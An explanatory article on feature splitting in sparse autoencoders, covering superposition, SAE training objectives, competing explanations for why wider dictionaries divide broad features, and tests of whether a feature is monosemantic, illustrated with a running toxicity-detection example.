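# Splitting broad concepts into finer features with sparse autoencoders

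## What does it mean to split a concept into finer features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few learned parts, called features, in the hope that each stands for something a person could name, such as French text or an insult. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output. When researchers train SAEs of different sizes on the same language model, they often find that a small SAE has a single feature for a broad concept, while a larger one has several features for narrower parts of it. They call this feature splitting.

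Suppose someone wants to find toxicity inside a language model, perhaps to monitor it or suppress it. Should she look for one thing, or for insults, threats, slurs and profanity separately? Ordinary usage does not settle the matter. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which describes a free service for scoring comments, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. That is one concept with one score. But the same service also gives separate scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack, severe toxicity and sexually explicit language. The documentation of the *perspective package*, a tool for querying the service, keeps these apart by what the comment does: a threat describes an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence, while an identity attack targets someone because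 of their identity, which is where most slurs would fall. (The service itself shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so its labels will soon be historical ones.)

These are all labels on text, and it takes experiments to find out whether a model's internal activity divides in the same places. Some engineers already assume that a broad concept corresponds to several features. For example, the toxicity detector in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a set of SAE features that fire more often on toxic text than on clean text.

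### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation with d numbers is a vector, a point in a space of d dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. The activation after layer 12 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the first 12 layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

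A single neuron, which is one number in such a list, can sometimes be used to detect toxicity. But neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that fired on both insults and Korean text would be of little use to a moderator, who wants a monosemantic unit, one that responds to a single coherent concept.

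Why would a network mix things up like this? The leading explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, so the properties have to share. (These properties are the "underlying features"; "feature" alone means a learned unit of an SAE.) Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Take two properties, f₁ and f₂, each present with probability p independently of the other, and store both in one number:

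h = f₁ − f₂

A reading of +1 means that the first property is present, −1 means the second, and 0 means neither. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they then cancel to 0. If each property appears independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². Two rare properties can therefore share a reading with few errors. If each appears in one text out of a hundred, the reading is wrong for one text out of ten thousand. However, the positive and negative readings need separate treatment, because the best purely linear readout recovers only half of the variance of each property, however rare the two are.

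Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can arise in other ways. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three. In one of them, a model stores two properties along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both properties, although the properties don't overlap. Under either explanation, directions are a better unit of analysis than neurons.

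The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space is the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, an activation h is approximately a weighted sum

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one underlying feature and each f is its strength on the present input. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which every underlying feature is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version faces counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has the opposite problem, since a handful of good examples can support it and almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim only becomes well defined once it names the model, the place in the model, the definition of the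 feature and the test data. "Toxicity is a direction" is not yet a claim that anyone could check.

Researchers have a few basic tools for checking the more careful versions. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on activations from labelled examples, here toxic and clean text. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Shi and colleagues note that probes can read many properties even from randomly initialised networks.

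Evidence that a model uses a feature has to come from interventions. In ablation, researchers remove a component and measure what changes. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three ways to do this: replace the component's activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on a different input. The effects can be small. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, ablating a neuron that detects French text raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. In steering, researchers add or subtract a direction in the model's activations and observe the output. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not be all of how the model represents refusal, and the same caution applies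 to toxicity.

### The sparse autoencoder

A probe needs labels, so somebody must decide in advance that toxicity is the thing to look for. An SAE needs no labels. It has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

z = σ(Eh + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

The matrix E has one row for each feature, and multiplying that row by h gives a score for how well the activation matches the feature. The function σ sets low scores to zero, so most entries of z are zero and only a few features fire. Each column of D is a feature's decoder direction, the vector the feature contributes when it fires. The vectors a and c are constant offsets. In an invented example, the activation for the last word of "You are an idiot" might be 2.0 times an insult direction, plus 0.7 times a direction for remarks addressed to the reader,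 plus very little else.

Training adjusts E, D, a and c to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher sets. The penalty uses this sum rather than the number of active features, which would be a more direct measure, because training by small adjustments needs a quantity that changes smoothly. However, an SAE could lower the sum without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every z and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate. Designers usually prevent this by fixing each decoder direction at length one.

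This loss depends only on how accurate the reconstruction is and how few parts are active, so an uninterpretable set of parts would score just as well as an interpretable one if it was as accurate and had as few active.

The width of an SAE, n, is the number of features in its dictionary, which is the full set of features it can use. Researchers choose the width. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same layer of 512 neurons. Nobody knows how many underlying features the network has, and the width is not an estimate of that number, so Shi and colleagues give the two quantities separate symbols. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Raising λ lowers L0 but usually makes the reconstruction less accurate.

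The common variants differ mainly in the function σ:

- ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero, so λ controls L0 only indirectly.
- TopK keeps the k highest scores on each input, which caps the number of active features at k without a penalty on their strengths.
- JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature.

### Two divisions that need not match

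"Splitting a concept" can mean two things. An analyst can decide to split a concept, as when the designers of a moderation tool give insults and threats separate scores. A concept can also split as researchers make a dictionary wider. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that breaks up into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general.

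In the punctuation case, the dictionary happens to divide the concept where a person would, but the two divisions can differ. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of Othello, a game played with black and white pieces. A person would start by dividing the pieces by color, but that was the wrong division for this model. Linear probes that tried to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. The probes reached 99% when the researchers instead tested whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

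Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurement for SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They tested 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using a concept with exact boundaries, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they picked the most selective feature that fires on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The tokens that feature fired on closely matched the tokens beginning with the letter in only about 5% of cases. The feature for "b", for example, also fires on getBean and listBox. The SAE had learned a neighbouring concept, something like "this letter near the start".

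The features also rarely preserved hierarchies between concepts. One concept is the parent of another if it is present whenever the other is. For example, "begins with 's'" is the parent of "begins with 'st'". Of 58,104 such pairs, only 0.8% stayed nested in the features, while 39% merged into a single feature. Spelling is an unusual test case, so these percentages should not be applied to toxicity. But if learned features miss the boundaries of such a clearly defined concept, it would be rash to assume that they separate insults from threats.

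One reason a feature may not match a concept is geometric. With a ReLU encoder, a feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single feature can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates all of the concept's examples from everything else. If a concept's examples are surrounded by other examples, no flat boundary can separate them, so no single ReLU feature can match the concept exactly, however long the autoencoder is trained.

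### Splitting as a relation between sets

To compare the two divisions precisely, it helps to forget about directions for a moment and treat a feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. A concept, likewise, becomes the set of its examples. Zhang and colleagues use this move to define feature splitting. A broad feature with firing set B, in a smaller SAE, splits into narrower features with firing sets N₁ to Nᵣ, in a larger one, when

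B ≈ N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nᵣ, and Nᵢ ∩ Nⱼ ≈ ∅ for any two different narrow features.

Together, the narrow features activate on roughly the same inputs as the broad one did, and hardly any input activates two of them. This low overlap fits the sparsity penalty, which would increase if several features were active on the same input.

In this small invented example, the SAE columns show features that an SAE might learn. A feature counts as firing on a sentence if it fires on any token in the sentence.

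| No. | Sentence | Analyst's label | Small SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are an idiot. | insult | B | P |
| 2 | Nobody could be as stupid as you. | insult | B | P |
| 3 | I will break your jaw. | threat | B | P |
| 4 | Watch your back, I know where you live. | threat | B | P |
| 5 | People from that country are vermin. | identity attack | B | Q |
| 6 | This damn article is a pile of crap. | profanity | B | Q |
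| 7 | Shut up, you idiot, or I will hurt you. | insult, threat | B | P |
| 8 | That was a damn good concert. | profanity | none | none |
| 9 | The train leaves at nine. | none | none | none |
| 10 | Thank you for the recipe. | none | none | none |

The broad feature B fires on the toxic sentences, 1 to 7. In the larger SAE, P fires on {1, 2, 3, 4, 7} and Q on {5, 6}. Together they cover all seven sentences without overlap, so by the definition B has split perfectly into P and Q. But neither matches any of the analyst's labels. P fires on hostility aimed at the reader, including both insults and threats, and Q fires on hostility aimed at anything else.

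The analyst's own division fits the same definition less well. Insult is {1, 2, 7} and threat is {3, 4, 7}, so they overlap on sentence 7. Profanity is {6, 8}, only one of which is toxic. In this set, insult and threat are therefore children of toxicity, but profanity only partly overlaps with it.

An SAE might end up with P and Q because they fire less often than features that followed the analyst's labels. Over the ten sentences, P and Q fire seven times in total, as often as B did alone, while four features that followed the labels would fire nine times. P and Q are therefore the sparser code, although no moderator would have drawn them up. Sparsity alone does not determine which features a real SAE learns, because it also has to reconstruct the activations. Shi and colleagues warn that a split may reflect the training objective more than any structure in the model.

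The definition also doesn't require the narrow sets to mean anything. Two features would satisfy it if one fired on the odd-numbered toxic sentences, {1, 3, 5, 7}, and the other on the even-numbered ones, {2, 4, 6}.

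## Why does a larger dictionary divide a broad feature?

Bricken and colleagues noticed this effect in 2023 when they compared dictionaries of different widths, and they named it "feature splitting". One example was base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

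One of the three features fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token. The tokeniser merges two adjacent digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token, and the digit feature makes a digit less likely to come next. The third feature, which nobody had been looking for, was harder to explain. It responded strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which encodes six spaces, and its other top examples also decoded into readable text.

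A second example was the word "the" in mathematical prose. In the smallest dictionary, one feature for it raised the probability of general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary of 16,384 features had narrower versions for particular fields. These raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier" in machine learning, "quotient" and "subgroup" in abstract algebra and topology, and "gauge" and "spacetime" in gravitation and field theory.

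To trace which features came from which, Bricken and colleagues linked two features if their strengths were similar on the tokens where one of them fired. Features both split and merged from one dictionary size to the next, so a narrow feature could be linked to several broad ones, and the links didn't form a tree. The definition of splitting as a division into separate sets fits base64 fairly well and mathematical prose less well.

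### Sensible and accidental splits in scientific text

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for splits in SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. Each embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole abstract. For each feature in a larger SAE, they found the feature in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular.

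Some of the results made sense. In astrophysics, all three main SAEs had a feature for periodicity, and larger dictionaries added narrower, related features. Only the largest had a feature for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a kind of active galaxy.

Some apparent splits made no sense. All three SAEs had a feature for luminous blue variables (LBV), a class of star. In the largest SAE, two other features had this one as their nearest match. One was for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi (LTB) models, which describe the universe as a whole, and the other was for Lyman break galaxies (LBG). The three topics have little in common except their similar abbreviations, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect that this similarity alone explains the matches. They also result partly from the matching method, which finds a parent for every feature in a larger SAE by taking its nearest neighbour in a smaller one,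 even if the feature is entirely new.

Many features didn't split. With the number of active features fixed at 16, more than 1,100 of the 3,072 features in the smallest dictionary kept almost the same direction in two larger ones. The count of these stable features dropped sharply when more features could be active. The three SAEs in the main comparison differed in the number of active features (16, 32 and 64) as well as in width, so width alone may not have caused the splits.

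So an explanation of splitting has to cover sensible cases, tangled cases and features that stay whole. There are three main candidates.

### Close neighbours that a small dictionary blurs together

Bricken and colleagues proposed the most optimistic explanation. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of features that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return. Many of these features would form tight clusters, because features with similar effects on the model's output should have similar directions. For example, a model might have several features for full stops in different contexts, all of which predict a space followed by a capital letter. A small dictionary has room for only one feature per cluster, so it learns a blurred version of the whole group.

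An invented example shows what the blurring costs. Suppose that insults, threats and identity attacks each have their own underlying feature, that all three directions have length one, and that any two have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If the dictionary has one slot for all three, the best choice is their average direction. It captures

(1 + 2 × 0.9) / 3 ≈ 93%

of the squared length of each. Two extra slots would recover only the remaining 7%, and a small dictionary probably has better uses for them. A large one eventually runs out of better uses, and the broad feature splits. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average would capture only 67%, so the split should come sooner.

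If this conjecture is right, a small dictionary summarizes the model's features and a large one gives the detail, so finding the correct width matters less. The conjecture also explains some features that had looked like mistakes. One feature in a small dictionary fired on every word whose first token was "P", whatever the context, which seemed a strange thing for the model to represent. In larger dictionaries, it split into many features for "P" in particular contexts, each with its own effect on the model's predictions.

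The main evidence is that narrow features predict different words, as the "the" features do. I think this is weak evidence, because another explanation would produce the same result. In a one-layer model, the layer under study affects the scores for the next word almost linearly. If the "topology" version of "the" were simply the sum of one underlying feature for "the" and another for topology, its effect on those scores would be the sum of their effects, so it would favour topological nouns too. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, and they mention that a token and a context together might be enough to describe such features.

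### Combinations that make the code sparser

On this second account, the narrow features are combinations of simpler ones, and the sparsity penalty produces them. Demian Till argued this in 2024. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, summarises the argument as the claim that an SAE with enough features should encode combinations of underlying features instead of the features themselves.

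*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates the idea with colours and shapes, an example it credits to Wattenberg and Viégas. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six underlying features. Their directions are perpendicular and have length one. The activation for a red triangle is

h = red + triangle

An SAE with six features can learn exactly these directions. Every input then activates two features, each with strength 1, so L0 is 2. The L1 norm, which is the sum of the strengths, is also 2.

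Now give the SAE nine features, one for each combination. The direction for a red triangle is red + triangle, shortened to length one:

w = (red + triangle) / √2

To rebuild the activation, this feature has to fire with strength √2, or about 1.41. Nothing else has to fire.

| | Separate colours and shapes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
| Active features per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
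| Sum of strengths (L1 cost) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the combinations have the lower loss whatever the weight λ on the penalty. But the dictionary no longer has a feature for red.

An ordinary ReLU encoder can implement this. If r and t are the strengths of red and triangle in the activation, the encoder can give the feature a score of √2(r + t) − √2. The feature then fires with strength √2 for a red triangle and does not fire for a red square or a blue triangle.

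A small dictionary has too few features to cover many combinations of properties. If four properties take ten values each, representing every value separately requires 40 features, while representing every combination requires 10,000. A small dictionary is therefore mostly limited to the separate values, while a larger one can add the most common combinations. The feature for "the" in topology is one such combination, joining a word with a subject as "red triangle" joins a color with a shape.

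A common combination can even take a slot that would otherwise go to a rare underlying feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a simple accounting in which a feature adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary lacks it and λ if the dictionary has it. A slot for a feature present in a fraction q of inputs therefore lowers the loss by q(1 − λ). By the same accounting, a slot for a two-part combination present in a fraction p lowers the loss by about 0.59λp, because the L1 penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. With λ = 0.1, the combination lowers the loss more if it is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature. A wider dictionary may therefore still miss a rare kind of threat.

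Parent and child concepts are an even easier case. Suppose the activation for a toxic comment is a shared toxicity direction plus one of three perpendicular directions, for insult, threat or identity attack. A dictionary with the parent and its three children needs four features, two of which fire on each comment. A dictionary with "toxic insult", "toxic threat" and "toxic identity attack" is both smaller and sparser, because it needs only three features, one of which fires on each comment.

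Dorrell proves a general version of this. In an optimal dictionary, one feature can never fire only when another does, as "labrador" does with "dog", unless the two have the same direction. The proof compares the angle between two features with the range of values that one takes while the other is off. Two independent features meet the condition easily, because each still varies freely when the other is off. But "labrador" is always off when "dog" is, so it has no range, and some small change to the code will always lower the loss. The pair becomes stable if "dog" splits into breeds, only one of which fires at a time, or if "dog" stops firing on labradors, which is feature absorption.

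Real SAEs seem to satisfy this condition on text like their training data. Dorrell checked 3,700 features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small, about 14 million pairs, and found no violations on the dataset from which the SAE's training data came. He did find violations when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code. On French text, for instance, a feature for French loan words fired whenever a certain grammatical feature did.

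This result means that a model may have a general toxicity feature even if a wide dictionary doesn't, because the SAE would split toxicity into narrower features whether or not the model has a general one.

However, the proof applies to an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty and the best possible encoder. O'Neill and colleagues, who used TopK SAEs, did find families of features in which a broad parent fires alongside narrower children. Under their loose criterion, two features could count as related if they fired together in just over a tenth of one feature's cases. Dorrell's condition rules out only the strict relation, in which the child never fires without the parent.

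### One feature that needs several dimensions

Both accounts so far assume that each underlying feature has a single direction. But some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which needs a plane rather than a single direction.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found rings for days and months in the language model Mistral-7B. When they moved an activation around a ring, the model's probabilities for day or month names changed, which suggests that the model uses the arrangement. An existing SAE had spread the months over many features. Of the 77 features they selected for responding to month names, the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months made up only 28% of the set's total activation.

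An SAE that has only single directions can cover a circle the way flat tiles cover a curved wall, with each feature responsible for a short stretch. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where individual features respond to limited stretches of the model's representations of years and of days of the week. ("Manifold" is the general word for a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.)

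How many tiles does an SAE need? Dalili and Mahdavi give a lower bound. Take an underlying feature that occupies d dimensions, and consider all its values of a given length t. Let k be the number of SAE features that may fire at once, and let ε be the largest error that one is willing to accept. If k is smaller than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough and the error is zero.

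A circle of radius 1 has d = 2. Suppose that only one feature may fire at a time and that the error must stay below 5%. A direction can rebuild any point on its own line through the centre. For a point on the circle at an angle θ from that line, the error is sin θ, so every point must be within about 2.87 degrees of a line. If N lines are evenly spaced, the worst point is 90/N degrees from the nearest one, so N must be at least 31.4 and the SAE needs 32 directions. If two features may fire together, two perpendicular directions rebuild every point exactly.

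Greater accuracy requires more directions, and the increase is steeper for higher-dimensional features. On the circle with one active feature, halving the error takes about twice as many directions. For a three-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound on the number of directions by four, and for a 16-dimensional one, by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.

These numbers don't carry over directly to ordinary SAEs. The theorem allows negative strengths, so one direction can represent both ends of a line, but a ReLU feature's strength can't be negative. With that restriction, the circle needs 63 directions instead of 32 when one feature may fire, and three directions, 120 degrees apart, instead of two when two may fire. The theorem also assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small continuous patch of directions. If the seven days were seven isolated points, they would not meet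 this condition, and seven directions would represent them perfectly. The bound therefore applies to days of the week only if context spreads each day over a continuous range of directions.

Training favors using more than two directions for a circle, even though most SAEs let far more than two features fire on each token. All the underlying features on a token have to be represented within that limit, and, as with the red triangle, the L1 penalty favors one active feature over two. Representing the point on the circle halfway between two perpendicular directions takes a strength of 0.71 on each, a total of 1.41, whereas a feature that points straight at it needs a strength of only 1.

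Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, under an L1 penalty, adding any new direction within a feature's space lowers the average loss, even though the original directions could already rebuild everything. The theorem assumes that the feature's values are spread evenly over a circle, or a sphere in more dimensions, and that λ is not too large. The new direction helps because the penalty makes each strength smaller than its true value. With their scaling of the loss, the shortfall is λ along each of the two original directions, and these errors add up to λ√2 along the diagonal. A new feature on the diagonal adds only λ to the penalty per unit of strength, so using it lowers the total loss.

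They also tested the effect of a tighter limit on active features, using artificial data in which they knew the underlying features. For a 16-dimensional feature, about 32 SAE features supplied 90% of the reconstruction when 64 could fire on each input. When they cut the limit to 32, the number rose to about 647, and the reconstruction got worse. For a four-dimensional feature it stayed near eight. (Their proposed remedy is an SAE whose units are whole subspaces instead of single directions.)

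To test how far tiling can go, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. Finer tiling kept reducing the loss slightly, and the gains ran out only after dozens of features. If an SAE uses most of its features to tile common underlying features like this one, it may never learn the rare ones. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million underlying ones.

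But in the same paper, the SAEs did not tile the shape when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and adding features soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real networks, and they leave open whether real SAEs waste features to this extent.

Not every group of related features traces out a curve or surface. O'Neill and colleagues rebuilt embeddings using only the features in each family they had found, then plotted the results. The points formed straight lines, and many came from documents that activated only one feature in the family. They concluded that the families were not manifolds. Tiling is a good explanation for the month features, but I would not apply it to the feature for "the" in topology texts without a similar test.

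### Splits with no meaning behind them

In all three accounts, the narrow features are pieces of something real, but an SAE can also split a feature where no real distinction exists. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, call this over-splitting. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". One property of these sentences is whether the name that appears once comes before or after the repeated name. Two features would be enough to represent this, but in one part of the model their SAEs used ten or more. Each fired on a small group of sentences, and the groups were mostly separate and had no clear meaning.

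This was probably not entirely due to overfitting to a particular dataset. When Makelov and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds or different data, the features resembled the earlier ones more than they would by chance.

Makelov and colleagues then reproduced the effect in a toy model. The data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin. The obvious dictionary has two features, one pointing at each centre. They compared the best SAE of this kind with an SAE of 1,000 features whose directions they drew at random from the same two clouds. The random dictionary had the lower loss at every penalty weight they plotted. More training data would not remove this advantage, because they had not fitted the random features to any dataset. SAEs that they trained on the clouds also ended up with many active features.

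This numerical demonstration is not a formal proof, but it shows that the loss can favour many meaningless features over two meaningful ones. I would be careful about generalising it too far. Each centre has a squared length of 4, while the random scatter around it has an average squared length of 100. The difference between the clouds is therefore only about 4% of what the SAE has to rebuild, so most of the benefit of extra features must come from fitting the scatter.

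A larger dictionary doesn't automatically split every feature. In Dorrell's analysis of a simpler case, where the data vary along only one line, an optimal dictionary never needs more than two features, however many are available. It uses one if the property represented by that line is absent from more than half of the inputs, and otherwise two that point in opposite directions. For a feature to keep splitting, the activations it covers have to differ in direction as well as in strength. Differences in direction could come from finer underlying features, other properties that happen to be present, a curved shape or noise.

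If the dictionary is wide enough, though, any such difference can divide a feature. Dorrell shows that if the number of features is unlimited, there is an optimal dictionary with a separate feature for every data point, except that points on the same ray from a common centre can share a feature and points very close to the centre need none. That dictionary isn't a list of the model's concepts, so Bricken and colleagues' ideal dictionary, the one an SAE would return if it had unlimited room, can't be the limit of making an ordinary SAE wider.

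### Which observations would tell them apart?

These accounts all predict that a feature will split, so observing a split doesn't help us choose between them. But they make different predictions about other things that researchers can measure.

| | Close neighbours | Combinations | Tiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should splitting slow down? | When each underlying feature has its own slot | When the common combinations have slots | When finer tiles no longer reduce the loss |
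| How do the narrow directions relate? | Close together, in no fixed pattern | They share parts, like "red triangle" and "red square" | Each is very close to the next along a curve or surface |
| What happens if more features can fire at once? | Little change | Separate parts become affordable | A few shared directions can replace many tiles |
| What lies between two narrow features? | Nothing in particular | A mixture of their parts | An intermediate value of the same property |

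*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes an experiment on whether the number of features stops growing as the dictionary gets larger. It used small networks trained on a few artificial tasks, so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. The number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the size of the layer, provided the L1 penalty was adequate, but kept growing when the penalty was very weak. The plateau gives some support to the idea of a finite set of underlying features, at least in networks this simple.

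This result is compatible with the claim that the sparsity penalty causes splitting, even though the stronger penalty produced less of it, because the penalty has two effects. It increases the reward for using one combined feature instead of two, and it allows larger reconstruction errors. Dorrell shows that, with his scaling of the loss, a new feature can help only if the reconstruction error for some input is longer than λ. When λ is large, small differences between inputs no longer justify a new feature. Changing λ and counting features is therefore a poor way to choose between the accounts.

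The angles between features are more informative. In the colour-and-shape example, "red triangle" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, because they share one of two equal parts. On a circle with 63 evenly spaced features, neighbours have a cosine similarity of about 0.995. Michaud and colleagues suggest looking for decoder directions that are almost identical to their nearest neighbours. They found some differences between SAEs for language models and SAEs for vision models, but these were inconclusive. A high similarity would also fit a tight cluster of separate underlying features, so it can't establish tiling by itself.

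If the narrow features are sums of shared parts, their directions should form a more distinctive pattern, in which the step from "red triangle" to "red square" is the same as the step from "blue triangle" to "blue square". Researchers have also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first to see whether those directions break down into simpler parts.

Interventions can test whether the points between two features are meaningful. If a model represents the months as a ring, moving an activation part of the way from one month to another should pass through the months in between. Dalili and Mahdavi's experiment on Mistral-7B supports this for months. If two features are merely close neighbours, there is no reason to expect the points between them to be meaningful.

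One could run the same tests on toxicity. Suppose a wide dictionary has separate features for insults aimed at the reader, insults aimed at a group, threats aimed at the reader and threats aimed at a group. If these features are combinations of an act and a target, switching the target should shift the direction in the same way for insults as for threats. If they divide a continuous scale, such as severity, a point halfway between a mild feature and a severe one should make the model write something moderately toxic. If neither happens, but each feature has its own consistent effect on what the model writes, that would be some evidence that the model represents these kinds of toxicity separately.

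## How can one tell that a feature stands for a single thing?

To work out how a set of narrow features fits together, one first has to know what each feature responds to. It is easy to find a plausible label for a feature, but hard to confirm that the label is right. Bricken and colleagues developed a series of tests for this, and later studies of larger models mostly adapt them. Their most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script, one of 4,096 in a dictionary they trained on a single-layer language model. They chose it partly because a computer can recognise Arabic characters, which gives a definite standard to compare the feature with, whereas a concept such as insults has no such simple check.

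### Reading examples, including the weak ones

Reading the texts on which a feature fires most strongly is a useful first step, but it isn't enough to show that the feature stands for a single thing. A feature whose top examples are all insults may also fire more weakly on unrelated text. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples and respond to other things only at lower strengths. They therefore divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and read random examples from each.

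The best-known SAE feature has this problem. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The texts that activate one of these features most strongly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. But the essay *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by the paper's own ratings, the bridge is irrelevant to the median text where the feature fires. The essay estimates from a graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the firings.

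A label that fits only a feature's strong firings may still describe most of what the feature does, because strong firings generally change the model's predictions more than weak ones. But a monitor that raised an alarm whenever such a feature fired would mostly raise false alarms, and a higher threshold would make it miss some real cases.

Weak firings on unrelated text don't prove that a feature has two meanings. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the learned direction may differ slightly from the ideal one, which would make the feature respond weakly to something else.

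Too few random examples can also mislead. If 5% of a feature's firings come from a second, unrelated trigger, a random sample of twenty firings has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Sampling random text instead of random firings is worse. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so it won't show that the feature mixes the two.

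### Specificity

Specificity is the share of a feature's firings in which the concept is present. To measure it over millions of tokens, Bricken and colleagues wrote a formula, which they call a proxy, for how much more probable a string s is in Arabic script than in text generally:

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

They estimated these probabilities from token frequencies and from Unicode, the standard that assigns each script its own ranges of character numbers.

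Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, more than 600 times the base rate. The share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its strength is above 5. This rules out the usual kind of polysemanticity, at least for the strong firings.

But specificity doesn't measure how much of a concept a feature covers, so narrow features pass the test much more easily. Of the ten invented sentences from earlier, seven are toxic and three contain insults. Feature B fires on all seven toxic sentences, and P fires on the five that are hostile towards the reader. Another feature, W, fires only on the word "idiot", which appears in two of them.

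| Feature | Specificity for insult | Sensitivity for insult | Specificity for toxicity | Sensitivity for toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (the word "idiot") | 100% | 67% | 100% | 29% |
| P (hostility towards the reader) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| B (toxicity) | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

W has perfect specificity for insult, although it only detects a word. It also has perfect specificity for toxicity, so the test can't show which label is right. Any feature that fires only on examples of a concept gets a perfect score, even if it covers a small part of that concept. To score as well, a broad feature has to be right on many more kinds of text, including borderline ones.

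Comparing dictionaries by specificity alone tends to favor the wider one. If a "toxicity" feature splits into fifty features for particular words and phrases, each may look more specific than the original, even if together they miss many cases of toxicity.

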